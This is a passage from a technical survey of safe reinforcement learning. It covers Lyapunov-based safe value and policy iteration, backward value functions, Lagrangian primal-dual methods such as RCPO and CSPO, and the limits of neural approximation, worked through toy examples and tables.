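The baseline is still admitted, with ε(s) to spare in each state, and a new policy may use this spare amount. The simplest choice is the same extra cost at every step:

ε = [ d − D_B(s₀) ] / (expected number of steps under the baseline)

In slow-or-fast, let the baseline always go slowly. It has no cost and takes three steps, so ε is 2/3.

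| Steps left | Allowance L | Highest permitted probability of "fast" | Expected return from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 14/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The allowance falls by 2/3 at each step, so the agent can go fast with probability 2/3 each time. Its expected cost is 2 and its expected return is 7. No policy within this limit does better, because going slowly at every step returns 3 and each unit of cost adds 2.

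In 8 runs out of 27, however, the agent goes fast three times and its cost is 3. After two fast steps it should slow down to stay within 2, but its allowance is still 2/3 because L depends only on the number of steps left. An agent whose state includes the budget also has a return of 7, and its cost never exceeds 2.

#### Where to put the extra cost

ε doesn't have to be the same everywhere. Chow and colleagues' general version chooses ε(s) to make its sum over all states as large as possible, subject to the unused budget. The solution puts the entire extra cost in the state that the baseline visits least often. If the unused budget is 2 and the baseline passes through some state in one run out of a hundred, that state gets an extra cost of 200 and the others get nothing.

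A large sum may not be useful to the agent. In slow-or-fast, the baseline visits every state once, so every way of dividing the budget of 2 gives the same sum. Putting it all on the first step gives allowances of 2, 0 and 0. The agent then goes fast once, for a return of 5, and leaves half of its budget unused. To break such ties, Chow and colleagues add a small term to the optimisation, such as an entropy bonus, which would lead to the equal division here. Their learning algorithms use the constant version.

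### The safe Bellman operator

With L fixed, the safe Bellman operator is

(T_L V)(s) = max over admitted π(· | s) of Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V is zero after the end of the episode. (Chow and colleagues minimise a task cost, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The maximum is over probabilities of actions, whereas the ordinary operator picks a single action. Finding this maximum requires solving a small linear program in each state. Choosing probabilities lets the policy randomise, which the best policy under a limit on average cost may have to do, as the first section explained.

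The operator is a contraction and is also monotone, meaning that if one value table is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after both are updated. The admitted set depends on L but not on V, so the same choices are available for both tables, as with a fixed set of safe actions.

Without a discount factor, a single update may not shrink the largest difference between two tables. Chow and colleagues therefore divide the difference in each state s by a weight ρ(s), the longest expected time to the end of the episode under any admitted policy. If the weighted difference is at most x in every state, the unweighted difference in s after an update is at most x times the expected weight of the next state. That expected weight is at most ρ(s) − 1, because one step has passed. Each update therefore multiplies the largest weighted difference by at most the largest value of (ρ(s)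 − 1)/ρ(s) over all states. In slow-or-fast, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, so this factor is 2/3.

This proof assumes that every policy finishes in bounded time. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem restrictive, but training episodes usually have a time limit, and a discount factor below 1 would also be enough.

### Safe value iteration

The full algorithm updates the values and the allowances in turn. In each round it does the following:

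1. Calculate the current baseline's expected cost from every state.
2. Divide the unused budget into extra costs ε(s) and calculate L.
3. Update every Q-value to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, using the admitted probabilities with the highest expected Q-value there.
4. Choose the best admitted probabilities in each state. The resulting policy is the next baseline.

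In the first round ε is zero, so only "slow" is allowed in slow-or-fast. Once the allowances are 2, 4/3 and 2/3, an update from a table of zeros gives the start a value of 7/3, the next state 14/3 and the third 7.

Every policy produced during the iteration meets the limit on expected cost, even while the Q-values are still wrong, because which policies are allowed depends only on L. With a failure penalty, by contrast, the greedy policy in stay-or-dash was still unsafe after two rounds.

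#### Improving the baseline

The stay-or-dash example shows what the repeated baselines achieve. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) restates the condition with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the next state's allowance. Suppose the limit on expected discounted cost is again 0.405 and the baseline always stays. The baseline has zero cost, so the whole 0.405 is available, which allows an extra cost of 0.0405 per step.

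The allowance in A is then 0.405. In B it is 1.305, made up of 0.9 for the coming failure and 0.405 for the extra costs. If the agent dashes with probability p, the condition is

0.9 × [ 1.305p + 0.405 × (1 − p) ] ≤ 0.405

so p can be at most 0.05. The new policy doesn't use the whole budget, so making it the next baseline leaves room for another improvement. If each baseline is evaluated fully before the next update, the results are:

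| Policy | Probability of dashing | Expected discounted cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| After one update | 0.050 | 0.279 | 10.48 |
| After two | 0.073 | 0.355 | 10.61 |
| After three | 0.083 | 0.384 | 10.66 |
| Limit | 0.091 | 0.405 | 10.70 |

The probabilities approach 1/11, which is optimal for this limit. If the limit were zero, the allowance would be 0 in A and 0.9 in B, and the agent could only stay.

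The table follows a variant called safe policy iteration. Chow and colleagues prove that its return never gets worse from one round to the next, and that its policies converge if the optimisation includes small terms to break ties. For safe value iteration, they prove that each policy meets the limit, but their argument for convergence is weaker. It compares the iterated values with the return of the sequence of policies that produced them, and doesn't show that the policies and allowances converge. The contraction proof doesn't show this either, because L changes between rounds.

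### When the result is optimal

If L allows an optimal policy in every state, the fixed point of the safe Bellman operator is the highest return possible within the limit. Each maximum then includes the optimal policy among its candidates, so by monotonicity the fixed point is at least that policy's return. It can't be higher, because the policy that achieves it also meets the limit.

A suitable L always exists. Chow and colleagues prove that some extra cost, possibly negative in places, makes L equal to the optimal policy's own expected cost in every state. The 2/3 per step in slow-or-fast does exactly this. But calculating it generally requires knowing the optimal policy, so they use an upper bound instead:

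ε*(s) = 2 · T · c_max · δ(s)

Here c_max is the highest cost in one step, and δ(s) is the total variation distance between the baseline and the optimal policy in s, which is the amount of probability that would have to move from some actions to others. With this extra cost, L admits the optimal policy if, in every state,

ε*(s) ≤ min{ [ d − D_B(s₀) ]/T, c_max · (T · c_max − D_max)/(T · c_max + D_max) }

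D_max is the highest expected cost of any policy from any state. The first term keeps L(s₀) within the limit. The second ensures that the extra cost is spread evenly enough for the optimal policy to fit within the budget in each state.

The baseline has to be very close to optimal to satisfy this condition. In slow-or-fast, the first term alone would require δ to be at most 1/9 in every state, but any optimal policy differs from the slow baseline by at least 2/3 in at least one state. The second term is zero, because always going fast costs 3, the most that three steps can cost. So only a baseline that is already optimal qualifies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method still found the best policy from the slow baseline. Chow and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to check because it depends on the distance to an unknown policy.

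When the allowances exclude every optimal policy, the agent still meets the limit but may lose reward permanently. Suppose that going fast on the last step of slow-or-fast gives a reward of 9 instead of 3. The slow baseline leads to the same allowances as before, so the agent goes fast with probability 2/3 at every step, for an expected return of 11. Going fast on the last step and one earlier step would return 13. But the new baseline already uses the whole budget, so ε is zero and L doesn't change. The agent can't move unused allowance from an early step to the last one, so its return stays at 11 in every later round.

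### Experiments on a grid

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal on the far side. Each move gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent moved in a random direction. Each time step on an obstacle had a safety cost of 1, and the expected total safety cost per episode could be at most 5. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. They varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 trials.

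In the first set of tests, the algorithms knew the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest safety cost. Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both met the limit at every obstacle density. Safe policy iteration also earned good returns at every density. Safe value iteration's returns were close to optimal with few obstacles but fell as obstacles became denser, which Chow and colleagues attributed to numerical instability. A Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but exceeded the limit at high densities.

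Two older, more cautious methods also met the limit but hardly improved on the starting policy. One of them caps the expected cost of each step at d/T, which is 5/200 = 0.025 here, so the agent can almost never cross an obstacle deliberately.

The Lyapunov condition is more flexible because the agent can save up allowance by shortening its route. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the baseline reaches the goal in 60 steps without touching an obstacle. The extra cost is then 5/60, or 1/12, per step. The agent may enter an obstacle if the baseline would need at least 12 fewer steps to reach the goal from there than from the current square. A 60-step route has room for at most five such shortcuts, which keeps the total cost within the limit.

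On a grid of 60 by 60 squares, each round of either safe algorithm took about 25 seconds. Safe value iteration needed around 200 rounds, or roughly 5,000 seconds in total, while safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds, or roughly 1,500 seconds. Solving the whole problem as a linear program took over 9,500 seconds, though it does guarantee the optimum.

In the second set of tests, neural networks learned the values from experience, using either the agent's position or a picture of the grid. Training began with a random policy, so there was no safe baseline at first. Once the algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies were safe too, and some earned nearly as much as agents without a limit. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and were more likely to exceed the limit, even though their multiplier came from an extensive search. All this evidence comes from one kind of navigation task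 with a single cost, so it isn't clear how far the results generalise.

The algorithms also assume a small number of actions, because they solve a linear program over the action probabilities. The 2019 paper extends them to continuous actions, such as the speed of a wheel, by correcting either the policy's parameters or each proposed action so that the condition approximately holds. Chow and colleagues tested this version on simulated robots and on a real robot navigating indoors. They report a better balance between task performance and safety than with constrained policy optimisation or a Lagrangian method.

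### Looking back at the cost already incurred

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also replace a limit on the average total cost with a condition in each state, but they don't construct an allowance. An ordinary value function predicts what follows a state. Their backward value function B(s) estimates the expected cost that the agent has incurred before reaching s, averaged over all the ways of getting there under the current policy. For this average to be well defined, they assume that the process is ergodic, so that the agent's long-run visit frequencies don't depend on where it started. The condition in each state is

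B(s) + expected cost from s onwards ≤ d

In slow-or-fast with a limit of 2 and a current policy that always goes slowly, both terms are zero at every step. Going fast on any one step adds only 1, so the condition permits it on all three. If the agent went fast on all three, its cost would be 3, which exceeds the limit. The policy can therefore change only a little in each update, with the costs recalculated between updates. The Lyapunov allowances divide the budget between the steps beforehand, so the agent can change its behaviour in every state at once.

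Although the condition accounts for past cost, it doesn't enforce the limit on every run either. If the agent goes fast with probability 2/3 at each step, its backward value with one step left is 4/3, whether its actual cost so far is 0, 1 or 2.

The condition can also be stricter than the original limit, because it must hold in every state, not only at the start. Suppose the earlier robot, which a coin toss sends to one of two buildings, makes only one trip. In the second building, a fast trip earns more reward than a slow one but costs 2. If the expected cost before the toss is limited to 1, the robot can make the fast trip every time it is sent there. Under the backward condition, it can do so only half of those times, because B is zero on arrival and the expected cost from there can be at most 1.

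The Lyapunov method starts more cautiously here. With a slow baseline and equal extra costs, the first update permits the fast trip with probability 0.25. The next two updates raise this probability to 0.44 and 0.58, and later ones move it towards 1. The allowance for the second building rises towards 2 while the allowance for the first falls towards zero, so their average stays within the limit.

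## How Lagrangian primal-dual methods differ

A Lagrangian method leaves the Bellman operator unchanged and subtracts λ times the safety cost from the reward, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent solves an ordinary decision problem with this modified reward. The algorithm then compares the agent's cost with the limit, raises λ if the cost is too high, lowers it if the cost is below the limit, and repeats. The multiplier acts like a failure penalty, except that the algorithm finds its size during training.

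### From a limit to a price

Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected cost, which a CMDP limits to d. The Lagrangian combines the two in one formula:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best one within the limit.

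Primal-dual methods reverse the order and fix λ first. The terms of the Lagrangian then group by time step:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ) ] + λd

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes L for a given λ is the greedy policy of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. Q-value iteration finds it, and the contraction proof applies unchanged. The maximum of L for a given λ is the dual function D(λ). It is never below the best return among policies within the limit, because those policies have C(π) ≤ d and the term λ(d − C(π)) is therefore never negative. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ).

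In stay-or-dash, let entering F have a cost of 1 and let the limit on expected discounted cost be 0.405, as before. Each stay before a dash shrinks the extra return of 1.4 and the cost of 0.81 by the same factor, so every policy, including random ones, satisfies

return = 10 + 1.728 × cost

The best permitted return is 10 + 1.728 × 0.405, or 10.70.

| Multiplier | Dash at once, after the price | Stay forever | Greedy policy | Its cost | D(λ) |
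|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.40 | 10 | Dash | 0.81 | 11.40 |
| 1.70 | 10.02 | 10 | Dash | 0.81 | 10.71 |
| 1.728 | 10.00 | 10 | All policies tie | 0 to 0.81 | 10.70 |
| 1.75 | 9.98 | 10 | Stay | 0 | 10.71 |
| 2 | 9.78 | 10 | Stay | 0 | 10.81 |

The dual function reaches its minimum at a multiplier of 1.728, the same as the penalty threshold from the section on failure penalties, and this minimum exactly equals the best permitted return. But no multiplier makes a policy with a cost of 0.405 the only optimal one. The agent dashes at once and incurs twice the permitted cost if the multiplier is just below 1.728, while just above that value it never dashes and gives up 0.70 of return.

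### Why the two problems have the same value

Strong duality means that the lowest value of D equals the best permitted return. It holds for CMDPs because the agent may randomise. The three delivery routes from the section on random failures show what happens without randomisation. The quiet, middle and fast routes had rewards of 1, 1.4 and 3 and crash probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the limit on crash probability was 0.02.

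The dual function reaches its minimum of 2 at λ = 100. If the robot must commit to a single route, it can get at most 1.4 within the limit, which leaves a gap of 0.6. Letting it toss a coin between the quiet and fast routes closes the gap, because it then gets 2 on average with a crash probability of exactly 0.02.

The same reasoning works over many steps. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and mixing two policies mixes these frequencies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the problem has no duality gap even though return is not a concave function of the policy.

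Most convergence proofs also assume a strictly feasible policy, meaning one that meets the limit with something to spare. This keeps the multiplier bounded. Suppose some policy has a return of G and a cost that is m below the limit. Then D(λ) is at least G + λm for every λ. At the best multiplier D equals the best permitted return R*, so

λ* ≤ (R* − G)/m

In stay-or-dash, staying forever has a return of 10 and a safety cost 0.405 below the limit, so the bound is 0.70/0.405 = 1.728, which is exact. The bound grows as the margin m shrinks and gives no information at m = 0.

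### Alternating updates

After each round the algorithm changes the multiplier by

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η · (C(π) − d) }

where η is a step size. The slope of the dual function at λ is d − C(π), so this is gradient descent on D. With η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 1.70, stay-or-dash gives the following:

| Round | Multiplier | Greedy policy | Return | Cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
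| 1 | 1.7000 | Dash | 11.4 | 0.81 | +0.0405 |
| 2 | 1.7405 | Stay | 10 | 0 | −0.0405 |
| 3 | 1.7000 | Dash | 11.4 | 0.81 | +0.0405 |
| 4 | 1.7405 | Stay | 10 | 0 | −0.0405 |

The policy alternates forever between two extremes. Its average cost of 0.405 and average return of 10.70 are exactly right, but no single policy in the sequence has either value. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1.728, but the greedy policy still alternates. Stopping training after an odd round produces an agent that always ends up in F.

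The average meets the limit because the multiplier keeps a running total. Each update adds at least η times the excess cost, so after K rounds

average excess cost ≤ (final multiplier − starting multiplier)/(ηK)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as K grows if the multiplier stays bounded, which the strictly feasible policy is meant to ensure, but this can take many rounds. In stay-or-dash, an agent that starts with a multiplier of 0 dashes for 43 rounds before it first stays. After 1,000 rounds, the average cost may still be about 0.017 above the limit.

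To use the average as a policy, a designer can store all the policies and draw one at random at the start of each run. In stay-or-dash, half of the runs would then reach F after two steps and the other half never would, which is allowed because the limit applies only to the average. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer would have to keep every network.

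### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned this scheme into a deep-learning algorithm, RCPO. It simultaneously trains a critic network to estimate the value of r − λc, uses those estimates to update the policy network, and adjusts the multiplier λ more slowly than either network.

The separate critic matters for limits on quantities other than discounted sums, such as a motor's average torque over an episode. This average has no Bellman equation, so a critic can't learn it from one step to the next. RCPO instead trains the critic on the discounted sum of torque, as a guide, and adjusts the multiplier using the average measured over whole episodes.

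The convergence proof makes these assumptions:

- Returns are bounded for every policy.
- Every local minimum of the expected cost meets the limit, so an agent that keeps reducing its cost can't get stuck above it.
- Both step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite and fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The multiplier's step size becomes negligible compared with the policy's.
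- For the version with the guiding signal, every local minimum of the discounted cost must meet the true limit. With torque, a robot that never uses its motors satisfies both.

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, RCPO converges to a policy that stays within the limit. They don't claim that this policy is the best one.

Stay-or-dash seems to contradict this, because its policies never settle. The proof relies on the theory of learning at several speeds, which normally requires the policy found by the faster updates to change smoothly with the multiplier λ. In stay-or-dash, that policy jumps at λ = 1.728. Tessler and colleagues also motivate the method by saying that the penalised solution approaches the constrained one as λ increases. With a positive cost limit, the penalised solution can overshoot the constrained one. In stay-or-dash, every λ above 1.728 gives a return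 of 10 instead of 10.70. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore interpret the guarantees of primal-dual methods as statements about the average over training.

In the main experiment, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average torque below 25 per cent. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows RCPO next to whichever fixed weight earned the most reward within the limit.

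| Robot | RCPO: torque / reward | Best fixed weight within the limit: torque / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% / 72.7 | 2.4% / 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% / 591.6 | 24.6% / 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% / 1,138.5 | 15.7% / 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% / 606.1 | None |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% / 1,547.1 | 13.9% / −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% / 1,031.5 | 16.6% / 1,012.2 |

No fixed weight worked for all six robots. A weight of 0.1 kept four robots within the limit but not the swimmer or the humanoid, and it stopped the half-cheetah from moving usefully. Without any search, RCPO met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors RCPO, because the fixed weights were spaced by factors of a thousand or more and a finer search could have found better ones. On the walker, an agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than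 five times as much reward as RCPO.

### The right price can still allow an unsafe policy

Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which strong duality holds but a penalised agent may still be unsafe. The agent makes a single decision, taking a risky action with probability θ. With a discount factor of 0.1, the action's discounted reward and discounted risk are both 0.1. Expected risk is limited to 0.01, so the best permitted θ is 0.1.

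The failure penalty p comes one step after the reward, so it has an extra discount. The penalised return is

0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p)

The agent always takes the risk if p is below 10 and never does if p is above 10. At exactly 10, the penalised return is zero for every θ. The best policies then include the permitted optimum, θ = 0.1, as strong duality guarantees, but also θ = 1, which has ten times the permitted risk, and θ = 0, which earns nothing. A learning algorithm that solves the penalised problem perfectly could output any of them.

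Changing the limit to 0.05 would not change the penalised problem either. The best penalty would still be 10, and all policies would still tie. The limit enters the Lagrangian only through the constant λd, which does not affect the choice of policy.

These ties arise because the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise, and a random policy can be optimal in an ordinary MDP only if the actions it mixes have equal values. So whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, the correct multiplier leaves the greedy policy undetermined.

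In the deterministic problems that Massiani and colleagues study, the difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. A limit of zero bans failure, so the problem becomes an ordinary one inside the viability kernel, with a deterministic optimal policy that doesn't depend on where the runs start. The penalty then only has to exceed a threshold and doesn't have to balance reward against the safety cost.

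With d = 0, the excess cost is never negative, so the multiplier never falls. In stay-or-dash with η = 0.1, it rises by 0.081 each time the agent dashes. After 22 rounds it reaches 1.782 and the agent stays, which has zero cost, so the multiplier stops changing. If every action carries some risk, no policy meets the zero limit and the multiplier grows without bound. In a finite problem without discounting, the agent then ends up with the lowest possible failure probability, as it would with a severe enough Minmax penalty.

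### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and make use of it. In their example, a robot patrols a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 is optimal and makes the robot spend a third of its time in each place.

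No fixed multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ reliably produce this policy. Each visit to the base earns a reward of 1, and visits to the two sites earn λ₁ and λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot shuttles between the base and a site, so it spends half its time at the base. If either is above 1, the robot goes to the site with the larger multiplier and stays there. If both equal 1, all policies tie.

Their algorithm trains one policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs, so it learns in advance how best to act for every multiplier value. During deployment, the agent keeps updating the multipliers from the rewards and costs it observes. If it stays away from site 2 for a while, λ₂ rises and the policy sends it there.

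This resembles the counter in the endless version of slow-or-fast, where the average cost could be at most 1/3 per step. Going fast gives 3 − λ and going slowly gives 1, so the agent goes fast while λ is below 2. With a step size of 0.3, each fast step raises λ by 0.2 and each slow step lowers it by 0.1. If the agent goes slowly when the two are equal, it settles into going fast on every third step, as it did with the counter.

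Starting from λ = 0, however, the agent goes fast ten times in a row before it slows down, which exceeds the cost limit for ten steps by 6.7 units. It never makes up for this excess, which only becomes small relative to the length of the run. The method therefore suits a limit on the long-run average cost, but not a limit on the total.

The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that rewards are bounded, and that the estimates of each policy's average reward are unbiased. Under these assumptions, the agent meets every limit on its long-run average with probability one, and its expected return is within ηB²/2 per step of the best possible, where B is the largest distance between a one-step reward or cost and its limit. In this example, B is 2/3 and the bound is about 0.07 per step.

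In the patrol problem, a standard primal-dual method also met the requirements on average but reacted late. In one cycle, its policy switched about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier had passed 1, because it had to relearn the other behaviour each time. The agent with multipliers in its state had already learned both behaviours and switched immediately. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This test had no other reward, so it doesn't measure how much return the method gives up.

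### A limit at every step

Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, puts the multiplier inside the Q-function. The limit here is a condition g(s, a) ≥ 0 that must hold at every step, such as a minimum quality for a wireless connection. Every step gets its own multiplier, and the lowest value over all multipliers replaces the reward:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ r(s, a) + λ · g(s, a) ]

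If the action meets the condition, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the reward is unchanged. If it doesn't, the minimum is minus infinity. To keep the values finite, Gattami adds a floor:

Q(s, a) = max{ −cγ/(1 − γ), min over λ ≥ 0 of [ r(s, a) + λ · g(s, a) ] } + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is an upper bound on the size of any reward. In practice the calculation no longer includes the multiplier. Every forbidden action gets a reward of −cγ/(1 − γ), which the learner can apply as soon as it observes a violation, without storing a table of forbidden actions. This altered reward doesn't depend on the Q-table, so the operator is still a contraction.

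Gattami assumes that ordinary rewards are positive. The return after the next step can't exceed cγ/(1 − γ), so a forbidden action has a Q-value of at most zero, while a permitted action that leads only to further permitted actions has a positive one. The greedy policy therefore prefers the permitted action. (The theorem as stated declares a problem feasible only if every Q-value is positive, which would rule out any problem with a forbidden action. The argument works if the highest Q-value in each state is positive.)

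The floor is low enough to deter the forbidden action but not necessarily the actions that lead to it. In stay-or-dash, c is 6, so the floor is −54. Dashing is worth 6 − 0.9 × 54 = −42.6, and the agent stays. In the ten-step version, the agent collects nine rewards of 6 before the forbidden step. After discounting, dashing is worth 36.8 − 20.9 = 15.8, so the agent dashes.

Gattami's convergence theorem rules out this case by assuming that every state is reachable from every other under any policy. A policy that never breaks the limit then visits every state, so every state has a permitted action and none is irrecoverable. Stay-or-dash violates the assumption because the agent can't leave F.

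#### One multiplier for each state

A limit that must hold from every starting state needs a separate multiplier for each state, as in Yu and colleagues' method, described in the section on safe actions. With continuous states, a neural network has to supply these multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why multipliers from such a network tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. Raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network may also lose the penalty it learned there.

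Their remedy has two parts. The first is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term. For a single limit with excess cost x = C(π) − d, the policy maximises

R(π) − [ max{0, λ + ρx}² − λ² ]/(2ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the extra term. In stay-or-dash with ρ = 1, a multiplier of 1.70 now leads to a cost of 0.433 instead of 0.81, which the agent achieves by dashing with probability 0.103 on each visit to A. A multiplier of 1.75 leads to a cost of 0.383 instead of 0. From either starting point, the next multiplier, λ + ρx, is 1.728 and the next policy has a cost of exactly 0.405. The jump is gone because the effective price now rises with the policy's own cost.

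In the second part, the algorithm computes the target max{0, λ + ρx} for each state and trains the network to predict it, instead of moving the network's parameters slightly in the direction of the excess cost.

The convergence proof assumes that the network represents the multipliers exactly and that the cost is a convex function of the policy. Convexity fails even in stay-or-dash, where the cost rises steeply with the first few per cent of dashing and then levels off. The authors concede that convexity is hard to establish for limits on each state. They report that in simulation their algorithm was safer, earned more reward and trained more steadily than existing methods.

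In the practical algorithm, x is the expected discounted number of violations and the limit is zero, so x can't be negative and a multiplier's exact target can never fall. If an error makes a multiplier too large, the algorithm has no direct way to correct it. An overly large multiplier does no harm to an exact solution, by the earlier argument about zero limits, but with a network, a large penalty near a hazard may cause the learned policy to avoid safe states too.

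### Correcting violations sooner

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) criticizes both fixed penalties and multipliers. A fixed penalty needs careful tuning because a small one allows lasting violations and a large one makes the agent too cautious. A multiplier adjusts automatically but lags behind the policy, so the agent is unsafe while the multiplier is still small, and the multiplier has often grown too large by the time the agent is safe.

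They add that both methods ignore how quickly the cost responds to a change in the policy. Suppose a policy is 5 units over its limit. If moving the policy's parameters by one unit changes the cost by 10, the shortest step back to the limit has a length of 0.5. If it changes the cost by only 1, the shortest step has a length of 5. The length of an ordinary gradient step is proportional to the slope, so the step is ten times longer in the first case, where it may overshoot, than in the second, where the agent stays unsafe for longer.

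Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, keeps the multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over the limit:

(α/2) × (excess cost)²/(slope of the cost)²

The length of this term's gradient is α times the distance back to the limit, with α between 0 and 1. Both the correction and its gradient are zero once the policy is within the limit, so the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum are unchanged. Belouadah and colleagues report that, on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, the algorithm recovered from violations faster and earned more return within the limit than leading penalty and multiplier methods. They also introduced the recovery measures used in the comparison, which score methods on exactly what the correction is designed to do.

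A simpler alternative is to penalise only the cost above the budget d. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract κ × max{0, C(π) − d} and prove that a finite κ is enough if it is at least as large as the largest multiplier. In stay-or-dash, κ must be strictly larger, because at exactly 1.728 every policy with a cost between 0.405 and 0.81 ties. They also show that the worst-case error from using data collected by the previous policy grows in proportion to κ, so a very large value is a poor choice.

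The next table shows the cost the agent incurs in stay-or-dash if it fully optimises each objective. Each quadratic term has a weight of 1.

| Objective | Cost at a price of 1.70 | Cost at a price of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0 |
| Penalty on the excess only | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Lagrangian with a correction above the limit | 0.433 | 0 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.433 | 0.383 |

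The correction above the limit prevents a large violation but not an overcautious policy. The penalty on the excess gives exactly the right cost for any penalty weight above 1.728, so a designer can choose a weight well above that, as when the limit is zero.

Q-value iteration can't optimize any of the last three objectives directly. The excess depends on the policy's expected cost over the whole run, and a max or a square of that expectation doesn't split into rewards for individual steps. The plain Lagrangian does split, so the ordinary Bellman operator can solve it, but this is also why its greedy policy changes abruptly. Methods for the other objectives have to adjust a stochastic policy gradually.

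### What a designer doesn't need to know

Primal-dual methods such as RCPO need only samples of reward and cost, and RCPO can start from an unsafe policy. By contrast, a restricted maximum requires a set of safe actions, a shield requires transition probabilities, and the Lyapunov method requires a baseline that already meets the limit. A fixed penalty requires an estimate of its threshold, which may depend on the length of the longest path to failure.

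A Lagrangian method also suits problems where some risk is acceptable. If a delivery company permits a crash probability of 0.02, the multiplier rises or falls until the average crash probability is near 0.02, whereas a Minmax penalty would always send the robot along the quietest route. Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC in 11 environments, and in four of them a Lagrangian method earned more reward but was less safe. That can be the better result for a designer whose cost limit is above zero.

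Adding more limits takes little extra work, because each needs only one more multiplier and doesn't enlarge the state. Each final multiplier also gives the extra return available from relaxing its limit slightly. In stay-or-dash, raising the limit from 0.405 to 0.505 would add 0.173 to the best return.

Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier using an estimate of the policy's cost, so errors in that estimate can make the multiplier too high or too low. A network that learns from old data may estimate the cost of a policy the agent no longer follows.

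## What neural approximation does to the guarantees

Nearly all the proofs so far assume an exact table, with a separate entry for every action in every state. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such a table, so it uses a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs an estimated Q-value.

### Where the proofs stop applying

Adjusting a network's weights to correct one estimate also changes the estimates for other states, whereas an update to a table can change a single entry. As a result, an update that would shrink errors in a table can enlarge them in a network.

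Suppose state X leads to state Y, Y leads back to itself, and neither gives any reward, so both true values are zero. An approximator with a single weight w gives X the value w and Y the value 2w. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman target for both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The least-squares fit to both targets gives a new weight of 1.08w. Each round therefore increases the error by 8 per cent, and after 30 rounds it is ten times its original size. If the values were stored in a table, the same update would shrink the error by a tenth each round.

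The proofs also need full coverage, because Q-learning converges to the correct table only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A network estimates a value even for actions missing from its data, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) that using neural networks takes a method outside its theoretical framework. They consider it unclear how to give guarantees for any safe learning method without a model of its environment, including their own.

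#### Violations during training

Even with an exact Q-table, a safe fixed point does not guarantee safety during training, because an agent that learns from experience usually has to fail before it knows what to avoid.

Marchesini and colleagues point out that the usual cost signal, which is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, makes this worse because the agent has to collide many times to learn which areas are dangerous. After a collision, their method samples states close to the crash and sets the penalty to the fraction of them in which the current policy would choose the same action. One collision therefore provides information about a whole area. They report far fewer visits to unsafe states in simulated robot navigation, but a designer has to decide how large the area should be.

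Some experiments count violations during training. Others test only the finished policy, so their results can't support a claim about safety during learning.

### How much error a safe policy can tolerate

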